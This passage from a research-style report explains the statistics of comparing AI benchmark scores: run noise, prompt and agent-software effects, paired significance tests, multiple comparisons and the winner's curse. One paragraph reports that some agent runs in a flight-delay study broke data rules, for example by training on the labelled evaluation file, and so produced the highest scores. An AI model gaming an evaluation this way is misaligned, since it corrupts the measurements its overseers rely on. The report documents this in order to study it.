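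The clustered standard error, with each question as a group, already includes both kinds of variation, so a tester needs the separate parts only for deciding what to buy. If adding a question costs $c_q$ and each run of it costs $c_r$, the most precise test for a given budget has

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_q}{c_r}}$$

runs per question. With equal parts, as for DeepSWE-preview, and questions that cost 100 times as much as a run, that is ten runs. If the questions already exist and cost nothing extra to prepare, it is one run, and the tester should use every question available. On the 99 programming problems, precision changed little around the best number of runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* concludes that the main reason to repeat a test of that kind is to measure the two parts in the first place.

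### Fifty-two runs of one task

When a test has only one task, averaging over questions cannot reduce the within-question part of the noise. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late and asked them to improve it. They scored the resulting programs on one million flights the agents had not seen, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The original program scored 0.7148. They paired each of three agent programs with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same data, instructions and computing budget.

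The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest averages of the six pairings. Comparing two pairings on the same model by the average of three runs each put the weaker one ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. These figures leave out ten runs that broke the rules on data, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file. They included the seven highest of all 312 scores, so a tester who ran each pairing once and looked only at the score might have picked a rule-breaking run as the leader.

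They also replaced one of the models, GLM-5.3 Flash, with the larger GLM-5.3 and ran another 156 attempts. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, a difference more than seven standard errors from zero. But if a tester ran each model once, the smaller one would score higher 28% of the time.

Averaging over hundreds of tasks reduces this noise, so scores on SWE-Bench Verified vary by only a point or two between runs. The study covers one task with one dataset, and the developers of the hosted models could have changed them between runs. The amount of noise it found is also specific to the year of the flight data. On flights from the following year, the standard deviation fell to 0.0060 and the spread of the averages to 0.0021.

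### How many runs to buy

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of each model a tester needs in order to detect a true difference $\Delta$ when single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$:

$$n_{\text{runs}} \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The value $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ limits false alarms to 5%, and $z_\beta = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1.5$ points and a difference of $\Delta = 2$ points, the formula gives $2 \times (2.8 \times 0.75)^2 = 8.8$, which rounds up to nine runs. For a one-point difference it gives 35.3, or 36 runs, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. The three columns use the lowest, median and highest observed standard deviations.

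| True difference | $\sigma = 0.7$ | $\sigma = 1.5$ | $\sigma = 1.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use almost the same formula, $16\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. To tell the two most different agent programs apart, a tester would need about 39 runs of each with GLM-5.3 and about 113 with GLM-5.3 Flash. Detecting the larger model's advantage over the smaller one would take about 21. They calculated these numbers from differences they saw in the data, so the numbers are optimistically low.

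The nine runs test only whether one model is better than another on these 500 tasks. The formula leaves out variation between questions, so it doesn't account for the chance that the tasks happen to suit one of the models. Much, but not all, of that variation cancels when both models take the same questions. On a benchmark of this size, single-run comparisons are reliable only when scores differ by roughly ten points or more.

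### The cost, and cheaper designs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran two models on their own hardware for a total of 80 passes through the 500 tasks, which took about 3,500 hours of graphics processor time, or about 44 hours a pass. At that rate, detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes 18 passes and nearly 800 hours, and a one-point difference takes 72 passes and more than 3,000 hours. Newer and larger models cost more to run. At the list prices in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the 39 runs of each agent program with GLM-5.3 on a single task would cost about $750.

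Testers can save money by spending less on grading. Some benchmarks use other AI models to grade open-ended answers, and the grades can vary too. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that generating new answers moved the score much more than regrading the same answers, so extra money should go to new answers. Three runs may also be nearly as good as five. On *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, at least 97% of three-run averages were within 0.02 of the five-run average on every measure, though some of this agreement is automatic because the three runs were among the five.

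*DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) goes further, running a handful of selected tasks once each. Conn started from published results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks, with four attempts per task. For each task, he repeatedly drew one attempt per model and measured how well the results correlated with the models' scores on the full benchmark. DeltaSelect ranks tasks by the low end of their correlations across draws and takes them in order until the budget runs out. It scores a program by the share of new tests it passes, rather than pass or fail, so a nearly correct program still earns credit. Only 22 of the 113 tasks reached a correlation of 0.5 with this scoring, and only 11 would have with pass or fail.

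In Conn's example, the full benchmark separates Claude Opus 5 from Gemini 3.6 Flash by 20.3 points, using attempts that cost $3,063.63. DeltaSelect would need nine tasks and $113.08 to find a significant difference. Conn projected this from the published data rather than running the test. He chose the pair because the gap was already clear. When he repeated evaluations without changing anything, the score moved by 0.7 to 4.3 points in three cases and by 5.6 in another.

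Conn intends DeltaSelect for developers who want to check frequently whether a change to their own agent helped, and he says it should not be used to rank models. Using it to estimate lag has a further problem, because it picks tasks by how well they tracked the scores of old models, and lag estimates concern new ones.

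## Checking how far prompts, agent software and budgets move a score

Repeated runs show how much a score varies under one set-up, but not what the model would have scored with another prompt, other agent software or a larger token budget.

Write $S_{ma}$ for the score of model $m$ in set-up $a$:

$$S_{ma} = \mu_m + \beta_a + \gamma_{ma} + \varepsilon_{ma}.$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the model's average over all the set-ups that a competent tester might choose, and $\beta_a$ is the amount by which set-up $a$ raises or lowers every model's score. The interaction $\gamma_{ma}$ is what model $m$ gains or loses in set-up $a$ beyond that common shift, and $\varepsilon_{ma}$ is the random error from questions and runs. If a tester runs a leader $L$ and a follower $F$ in the same set-up, $\beta_a$ cancels and the gap between them is

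$$S_{La}-S_{Fa} = (\mu_L-\mu_F) + (\gamma_{La}-\gamma_{Fa}) + (\varepsilon_{La}-\varepsilon_{Fa}).$$

Adding runs and questions shrinks only the last bracketed term. If the two models ran in different set-ups, the gap still includes the difference between the two values of $\beta$.

A developer that tunes its model to a test, or writes a prompt that suits only its own model, makes $\gamma$ positive for that model. In the invented case of Alder and Birch, five points gained this way would make Birch 2's lag look two months too short, the same error as with five points gained from practice on public questions. The lag would look too long if the tester's agent software happened to suit the leader's models.

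### The set-up behind GLM-5.2's scores

CAISI ran its three mathematics benchmarks with a prompt that Z.ai published for GLM-5.2. The prompt asks for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. It contains no mathematical advice, but scores were 5–10% lower without it. If that holds for OTIS AIME, GLM-5.2's score would fall from 98.6% to between 89% and 94%, a drop of at least six times the reported standard error.

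With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which both scored 97.1%. Without it, GLM-5.2 would fall behind them, unless they were also given the prompt and would lose as much without it. CAISI did not state whether they were. Mathematics makes up three of the 15 benchmarks in the overall measure, so the effect on GLM-5.2's six-month lag should be smaller, but CAISI did not publish an estimate of the lag without the prompt.

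CAISI also chose to run GLM-5.2 with its parameters stored as 8-bit numbers instead of the original 16-bit ones, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to its users. As a check, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on two question-and-answer tests, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, which makes a major error in the serving software unlikely. The check is weaker evidence about long agent tasks, where a small loss of accuracy at each step can add up.

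For most agent tasks, CAISI used a general-purpose agent and limited each attempt by "weighted tokens". Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts 23%, and every token it reads, including repeats, counts another 2%. The limit was 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified and a million on PortBench and CTF-Archive. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), the agent software and the token budget.

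The effects of these choices cancel in a comparison made entirely by CAISI only if they lower every model's score equally, and a budget probably doesn't. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired benchmark of 642 software tasks, reports how many tokens models used per solved task. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million with one agent program and 2.6 million with another, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million with every program. These are raw counts, so they can't be compared directly with CAISI's limits, but a tight budget would affect GLM-5.3 before Kimi K3. If the follower's score comes from CAISI and the leader's from another tester, the estimated lag also includes the whole difference between the two set-ups.

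### Two ExploitBench scores for one model

CAISI published two scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. The assessment dated 8 July gives 21.4 ± 0.9%. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), released on 23 July and updated on 12 August, gives 24%.

The settings for the first score are public. CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run in Inspect, a software framework for AI evaluations, and adjusted Inspect's standard agent to closely match the public version of the benchmark. It turned on a feature called AutoNudge and allowed 300 messages per attempt. For the second score, UK AISI / CAISI did not publish the agent software, the message limit or the number of runs, and did not list what the August update changed, so it is unclear whether the settings changed.

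Chance could explain the 2.6-point difference. If each score has a standard error of 0.9 points, the difference has a standard error of 1.3, and 2.6 is twice that. The 0.9 is only a rough guide, because it seems to treat flags from the same flaw as independent. One run has 656 flags, so 2.6 points is 17 flags, about as many as a single flaw offers.

Kimi K3 scored 32% in the second publication, 8 points above GLM-5.2's score there and 10.6 points above GLM-5.2's score in the first. Using the older GLM-5.2 score would make Kimi K3's lead look a third larger.

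### Prompts, and a conclusion that depended on them

Well before the current models, researchers knew that prompts affect scores. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), work in 2022 showed that examples of step-by-step reasoning, or just a phrase asking for it, could raise scores substantially. In 2024 Sclar and colleagues found that open models were highly sensitive to formatting changes that didn't alter the meaning.

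Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) built the GSM-Symbolic test by taking 100 school mathematics problems and making 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers. They reported that models scored lower on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original 25 models, using a statistical model that gives each problem its own difficulty. The change in score was significant for eight of the 20 when tested individually, but for only one, Microsoft's phi-2, after a correction for running 20 tests at once.

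They then gave the eight models four other prompt formats. The table shows how many still had a significant change when tested individually, and how two of the eight scored on the 5,000 new versions.

| Prompt format | Significant changes (of 8) | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 47.4% | 27.5% |
| Reworded examples | 2 | 16.6% | 25.7% |
| Reworded, with fixed headings | 1 | 13.2% | 29.2% |
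| Answer as a Python function | 1 | 55.1% | 43.4% |
| Python function, with fixed headings | 0 | 49.9% | 44.1% |

Llama-3-8B is 20 points ahead of Mistral's model with the original prompt and 16 points behind with the fixed headings. It often returned an empty answer in the two reworded formats, so its low scores there reflect trouble with the format more than with the mathematics.

The re-evaluation does not show that the original effect was absent. Długosz and colleagues retested only the eight models that had shown a significant change in the first test, and some of those results were probably luck and would not have held up in any retest. Nobody knows how many of the other 12 would have shown a significant change in another format. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the new versions, which is consistent with a small general decline. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards,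 with at most 27 billion parameters.

Measurements on newer models give mixed results. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports Nvidia's tests of three models with several prompts per benchmark, which varied in wording, level of detail, position of the problem and answer format. Nvidia averaged eight runs for each prompt. The standard deviation between the prompt averages was 0.3 to 1.1 points for Nemotron 3 Nano and Qwen3-30B, and 1.0 to 1.9 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The smallest of these may reflect only random variation between runs, because if single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, averages of eight runs still have one of about 0.5. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports no significant prompt effect for any of eight models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. The leading models scored 97–99% whether they were given no special prompt, an instruction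 to act as an expert or a fixed answer format. Scores that close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to help, though a bad prompt could still have lowered them.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects. It altered questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks, or by paraphrasing them, and took the largest drop within each type of change. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, typos and other word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. Among six open-weight models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

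These numbers overstate the error in a typical lag estimate. Testers don't add typos on purpose, the largest of several drops is partly due to chance, and Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so their figures include run-to-run variance. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Nvidia's test, which is closer to the choice a tester faces, suggests an error of one or two points for small models that reason before answering. Much larger effects still occur, such as the 5–10% that Z.ai's prompt added to GLM-5.2's scores.

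### Agent software

For agents, the software around the model has moved scores much more than the prompt has. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where only the software changed. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard agent program and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on the standard program, a range about half as large as the gain from switching Opus 4.5 to Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 scored 58.6% with a public program and 72–75% with one from its developer, xAI.

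Public leaderboards show similar differences. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), among models that appear on the SWE-bench leaderboard with at least two agent programs, the median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores is 15.6 points. Among the five pairs of model and program with repeat submissions, the median gap is 5.4 points, so some of the 15.6 points does not come from the choice of program. The submissions also come from separate teams that put different amounts of effort into tuning.

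Effects are smaller in controlled comparisons of recent models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* has results for three open-weight models in three agent programs on the same 642 tasks.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 88.5% |

The choice of agent program explains 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds, and the choice of model explains 2.7%. Since variance is a squared quantity, a typical difference between programs is about a third of a typical difference between models. On *SWE-Serve* (2026), a test of 53 engineering tasks with three runs each, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% when run in the same program, mini-swe-agent. In their developers' own programs they scored 73.6% and 69.8%, a gap of 3.8 points, or two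 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and comparable leading models, the agent software often matters more than the model. Most of the variance between models in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* comes from Inkling, which is well behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and this is why the variance shares there seem to contradict the argument. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are 0.9 points apart on average, and changing the agent software moves their scores by 1.7 and 0.9 points respectively. In Pi, GLM-5.3 is ahead. For models this close, the argument holds even on a test where the software has little effect overall.

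Scores near 100% also hide some of the effect, since a program can't improve much on 97%. The spread between programs has narrowed as models improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a software-repair benchmark, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Better models may need less help from the software, or there may just be fewer unsolved tasks left.

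### Running every model in several set-ups

A tester can measure the interaction $\gamma$ by running every model in several set-ups that a competent user might choose without having seen the results. The tester should choose these set-ups in advance, because someone who tries ten prompts and reports three can produce almost any ranking of close models. The set-ups should not all come from one developer.

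Each combination of model and set-up needs more than one run. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the agent software moved one model's success rate on 15 customer-service tasks by up to 0.267, or four tasks. But rerunning one combination unchanged moved its rate from 0.733 to 0.867, or two tasks. With one run each, up to half of the largest software effect could be chance. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025), a test on university thermodynamics, handles this by running 17 prompts three times each. The scatter between batches was 0.05, so an average of three runs has a standard error of about $0.05/\sqrt 3 = 0.03$. The differences between prompts were clearly larger than that.

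The simplest analysis treats the gap between two models in each set-up as one data point. In the table above, Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.3 is 1.9, −0.6 and 1.3 points. The average is 0.9 points, the standard deviation is 1.3, and dividing by $\sqrt 3$ gives a standard error of 0.75. Three values give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, so a 95% interval needs 4.3 standard errors on each side instead of two. It runs from −2.4 to 4.1 points, so GLM-5.3 could be ahead. The same calculation puts Kimi K3 between 1 and 16 points ahead of Inkling. These intervals account for the choice of agent program and run-to-run variance, but not for the choice of the 642 tasks.

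A mixed model does all this in one step. It treats the set-up as a random effect, meaning that the set-ups tested are a sample from a wider population of possible ones. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted such models to 22 agent benchmarks. With $n$ questions and $A$ agent programs, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{A} + \dfrac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nA}}.$$

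The numerator is the variance of true differences between models. In the denominator, $\sigma_q^2$ measures how much the models' relative strengths change from question to question, $\sigma_\gamma^2$ how much they change from program to program, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the remaining noise. A reliability of 1 means the ranking would stay the same in a new test of the same kind, and 0 means the ranking is all noise.

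Adding questions does not change the term $\sigma_\gamma^2/A$. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited questions would raise the reliability of any of nine benchmarks by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three agent programs. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would help more, raising the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost about $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

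### The best set-up for each model

The alternative is to find the best set-up for each model and compare the best scores. This instead measures how much a skilled user can get out of each model. Its main weakness is that a score depends on how much effort went into finding the set-up.

| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One common set-up | Which model does better in this software? | The software may suit one model |
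| Several common set-ups | Which model does better across the software people use? | The result depends on which set-ups are on the list |
| Best set-up per model | What can a skilled user get from each model? | It rewards tuning effort and luck |

On the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and software, but 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models alone. A leaderboard can therefore rank products reliably and still be a poor guide to which developer has the better model.

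The best score from several set-ups is also too high on average, for the same reason as a record score. If ten set-ups are equally good and their scores differ by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the ten will on average be about 2.3 points above the true value, and the best of three about 1.3. A leader whose developer tried ten set-ups would therefore gain about a point on a follower whose tester tried three. Testers can avoid this by choosing the set-up on one group of questions and reporting the score on another. CAISI did this in its security tests of GLM-5.2. It used one set of cases to pick the strongest of 31 public attacks for each model, then measured how often that attack worked on other cases.

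The right test design depends on how the lag estimate will be used. A government worried about what attackers could do with an open-weight model needs results from the best set-up, because attackers will tune theirs. A claim that one developer's models are some months behind another's is better tested with several common set-ups, because the software around a model is easier to copy than the model itself.

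Whatever the design, the tester has to apply it to both models. The leader's model is usually months older, and agent software improves in the meantime. In the records that *Coding Agents Have Converged* draws on, one team submitted the same agent program with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three dates, and the submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks. If a tester compares a new follower in current software with the leader's score from early software, the lag comes out too short. The tester can avoid this by rerunning the leader's old models in the set-ups used for the follower, but only while the leader still offers those models.

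## Testing whether one model really scores higher than another

Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 questions and model B, in the same set-up, solves 390. The scores are 80% and 78%, and a tester wants to know whether chance alone could explain the two-point lead. A significance test produces a p-value, which is how often a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur if the two models were equally good. By convention, a lead is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This doesn't mean that the chance of the models being equal is below 5%, because the p-value is calculated by assuming that they are.

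The test covers only random error, so a systematic advantage can make A's lead highly significant without A being the more capable model.

### Two separate scores

If A and B answered different questions, the errors in their scores are independent and the variances add up. The standard error of the gap is then

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}.$$

With 500 questions each, the two scores have standard errors of 1.8 and 1.9 points, and the gap between them has a standard error of 2.6. The two-point lead is 0.78 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.44. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much almost half the time. This unpaired test requires only the two published scores and their standard errors.

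A lead can be statistically significant even when the two models' error bars overlap, so checking for overlap, as many readers do, is no substitute for the test. Suppose both scores have a standard error of $s$. Their 95% intervals extend $1.96s$ each way, so the bars overlap until the scores are $3.92s$ apart. But the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt2\,s$, so the gap is significant once it reaches $1.96 \times \sqrt2\,s = 2.77s$. On 500 questions with scores near 80%, a lead becomes significant at about five points and the bars stop overlapping at about seven, so a six-point lead is significant even though the bars overlap.

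Error bars of one standard error, like those in CAISI's charts of single benchmarks, mislead in the other direction. They stop overlapping once the scores differ by $2s$, or 3.6 points in this example, where the p-value is still 0.16.

No choice of error bar length works for comparing every pair of models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the example of two very similar models and a third that is unlike both. The gap between the similar models has a much smaller error than the gap between either of them and the third, and one bar per model cannot show both errors.

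### The same questions for both models

Usually both models answer the same questions, and some questions are hard for every model. If a test happens to include many of them, both scores fall and the gap changes little. The variance of the gap accounts for this with a covariance term:

$$\text{Var}(\bar s_A - \bar s_B) = \frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}.$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, and a larger covariance makes the standard error of the gap between their scores smaller. For right-or-wrong answers, the covariance is the share of questions both models solve minus the product of their two scores.

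A tester can get the same result by looking only at disagreements. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only A solves and $c$ the number that only B solves. The lead is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

A's two-point lead on the 500 questions means that $b - c = 10$, but the total number of disagreements, $b + c$, can vary a lot. The table shows three possibilities.

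| Only A solves | Only B solves | Correlation | SE of the lead | 95% interval for the lead | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 78 | 0 | 2.6 points | −3.0 to 7.0 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.58 | 1.7 | −1.3 to 5.3 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.04 |

The p-values come from a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores questions that both models solve or both fail, since these don't show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Of the 1,048,576 possible outcomes of twenty coin tosses, 21,700 have 15 or more heads, which is 2.07%. Doubling this to include equally large or larger leads for B gives 4.1%, so the lead in the last row is significant at the 5% level.

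When there are many disagreements, testers often use an approximation, calculating $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ and calling the lead significant if the result is above 3.84. With 40 against 30, this gives $100/70 = 1.43$ and a p-value of 0.23. Subtracting one from the difference before squaring it makes the approximation more accurate and raises the p-value to 0.28, the same as the exact test. The lead is not significant either way. With 15 against 5, the uncorrected approximation gives 0.025, well below the exact test's 0.041. The software package *evalci* uses the exact test below 25 disagreements and the corrected approximation above that.

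The row with 70 disagreements is much more realistic than the row with 20. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance per question is usually close to $p(1-p)$, about half the unpaired variance. At 80% accuracy this is 0.16, which means disagreement on roughly 80 of 500 questions. The rule comes from pairs with similar scores on right-or-wrong tests, and it doesn't account for questions that come in groups. Models that disagree on only 20 questions are probably closely related, such as two versions of one model, and a leader and follower from different developers are seldom that similar.

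### Repeated runs in a paired test

McNemar's test requires one right-or-wrong answer per question from each model. If the models attempt every problem seven times, the right procedure is to average each model's attempts on a problem, take the difference between the two averages, and calculate the standard error of the mean difference across problems. Treating the seven attempts as seven problems would repeat the mistake of pooling answers.

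Repeated runs help more when comparing two models than when estimating a single score, because most of the variance between questions cancels in the difference, leaving mostly run-to-run variance. For models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test with one attempt per problem needs a gap of 11 points for significance, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Pairing the two models' results by problem reduces this to eight points, as does averaging over many attempts. Doing both reduces it to between two and four points.

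The paired test requires question-by-question results, which many testers don't publish. Miller recommends that they at least publish the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' results, because the paired error then follows from the separate ones:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

A reader who has only the scores can assume that $\rho$ is about one half, which makes the error of the gap roughly equal to the error of one score.

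### How many questions a lead needs

The power of a test is its chance of finding a real difference significant. To find a true lead of $\delta$ with 80% power, a tester needs

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,V}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

questions, where $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single question. For two models near 80% accuracy that answer different questions, $V$ is $0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32$. Detecting a two-point lead then takes $7.84 \times 0.32 / 0.02^2$, or about 6,300 questions for each model. Pairing lowers $V$ and the number of questions with it.

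| Design | $V$ | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.32 | 6,300 |
| Paired, by the rule of thumb | 0.16 | 3,100 |
| Paired, disagreement on 14% of questions | 0.14 | 2,700 |
| Paired, disagreement on 4% | 0.04 | 780 |

Few benchmarks are this large. Solving the formula for the lead gives the smallest true lead that a benchmark of a given size will detect 80% of the time. The next table lists this lead for five of the benchmarks described earlier, with one attempt per question and both models scoring near 80%. The paired column uses the rule of thumb.

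| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable lead, unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | 30 | 29 points | 20 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 41 | 25 | 17 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 55 | 21 | 15 |
| CTF-Archive | 285 | 9 | 7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 489 | 7 | 5 |

The bell-curve approximation is rough for the three small tests, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If one model scores 80%, another needs a perfect score to lead it by 20 points, so a single run of OTIS AIME can rarely show that one strong model is better than another.

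Miller works a similar example with 198 questions, where making ten attempts per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable lead from 13.2 points to 7.5. These figures are slightly too high because Miller puts the variance of the true differences between the models at 1/9, while the stated assumptions give 1/12. The correct leads are 12.9 and 6.8 points. The same error affects Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, which is based on a calculation that detecting a three-point lead takes 969 questions. With the correct variance, it takes about 730.

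A test with low power also exaggerates the leads it finds. Suppose A's true lead is two points, and the models disagree on 70 of 500 questions. The standard error is 1.7 points, so A's measured lead is significant only if it is at least 3.3 points. Every significant result in A's favour then overstates the true lead by at least 1.3 points.

### Many comparisons at once

A ranking of ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and a tester checked every pair at the 5% level, on average two or three pairs would show a significant lead by chance.

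Two corrections are in common use, and both start by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. In Holm's method (1979), the tester compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, accepting leads until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false lead at or below 5%. In the method of Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), the tester finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$ and accepts the first $k$ leads. This limits the expected share of false leads among the accepted ones to 5%, which is a weaker guarantee.

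Suppose a tester compares a new model with five older ones.

| Comparison | p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Four of the leads are significant without a correction, three with Benjamini and Hochberg's correction, and two with Holm's. Holm's guarantee holds no matter how the tests depend on one another. Benjamini and Hochberg proved theirs for independent tests, and comparisons that share a model are not independent, although the method usually still works well for them. Holm's method suits a claim about one particular pair, where a single false lead does damage, while Benjamini and Hochberg's suits a survey of many pairs, where a few errors matter less.

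The number $m$ has to include every comparison the tester made, including unpublished ones. In a table of nine models from 2024 that *evalci* re-examined, three leads between adjacent models have p-values of about 0.02 or 0.03 before correction, but none remains significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs.

### The score of the top model

Even after the p-values are corrected, the winner's curse makes the top score too high on average, and an ordinary confidence interval around it contains the true value less often than it should, as *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains.

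Suppose five models all have a true accuracy of 80% and answer 500 questions. If their errors are independent, the best of the five scores averages 82.1%, and a 95% interval around it contains the true accuracy only 88% of the time. If the models share questions and their errors have a correlation of one half, the best score averages 81.5%. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), this upward bias is greatest when many competitors are close and nearly vanishes when one model is far ahead.

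*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) studies the problem in a US job-training trial at 13 sites. One site raised earnings by more than $6,500, while the others had little effect. The government copied the successful site's programme in 12 other places, and it failed. In simulations based on the trial, the ordinary estimate for the winning site was too high about 85% of the time, and 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But correcting the actual result for selection hardly changed it, so the winner's curse alone could not explain the failure.

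One remedy is to pick the leader using half the questions and score it on the other half, as testers can when they choose a set-up. But using fewer questions for each step makes the choice of leader less reliable and its score less precise. In the job-training simulations, splitting the data reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by more than a quarter.

Other methods use all the data both to choose the top option and to estimate its true value. A conditional interval contains the true values that are plausible given that this particular option came top. These intervals can be much wider than ordinary ones. In a study of the best neighbourhoods for children's future incomes, Andrews and colleagues found an average width of 21.5 percentile points for conditional intervals, against 1.1 for ordinary ones. They recommend a hybrid method as the default, which is valid on average over possible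 winners and had a width of 3.6 points.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, get shorter conditional intervals by choosing the winners at random, with odds that strongly favour the top scores. They tested the method on simulated rankings from head-to-head comparisons, the kind of data behind some AI leaderboards. An older conditional method gave intervals twice as long when the competitors were close and 30% longer when they were well separated. A leaderboard using the new method would sometimes name a winner that did not have the top score. The method also doesn't yet cover the gap between the winner and the runner-up, which matters more for estimating a lag than the winner's own score. Bakshi and colleagues leave that to future work.

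When frontier scores are inflated, the frontier seems to reach each level too early, which makes followers look further behind. The best open-weight model is also picked for scoring highest among its rivals, so its score tends to be inflated too, which cancels part of the bias. Estimates for low-ranked entries are biased downwards, according to *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022), so the estimated gap between the top and bottom of a league table is on average too large.

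### Intervals for ranks

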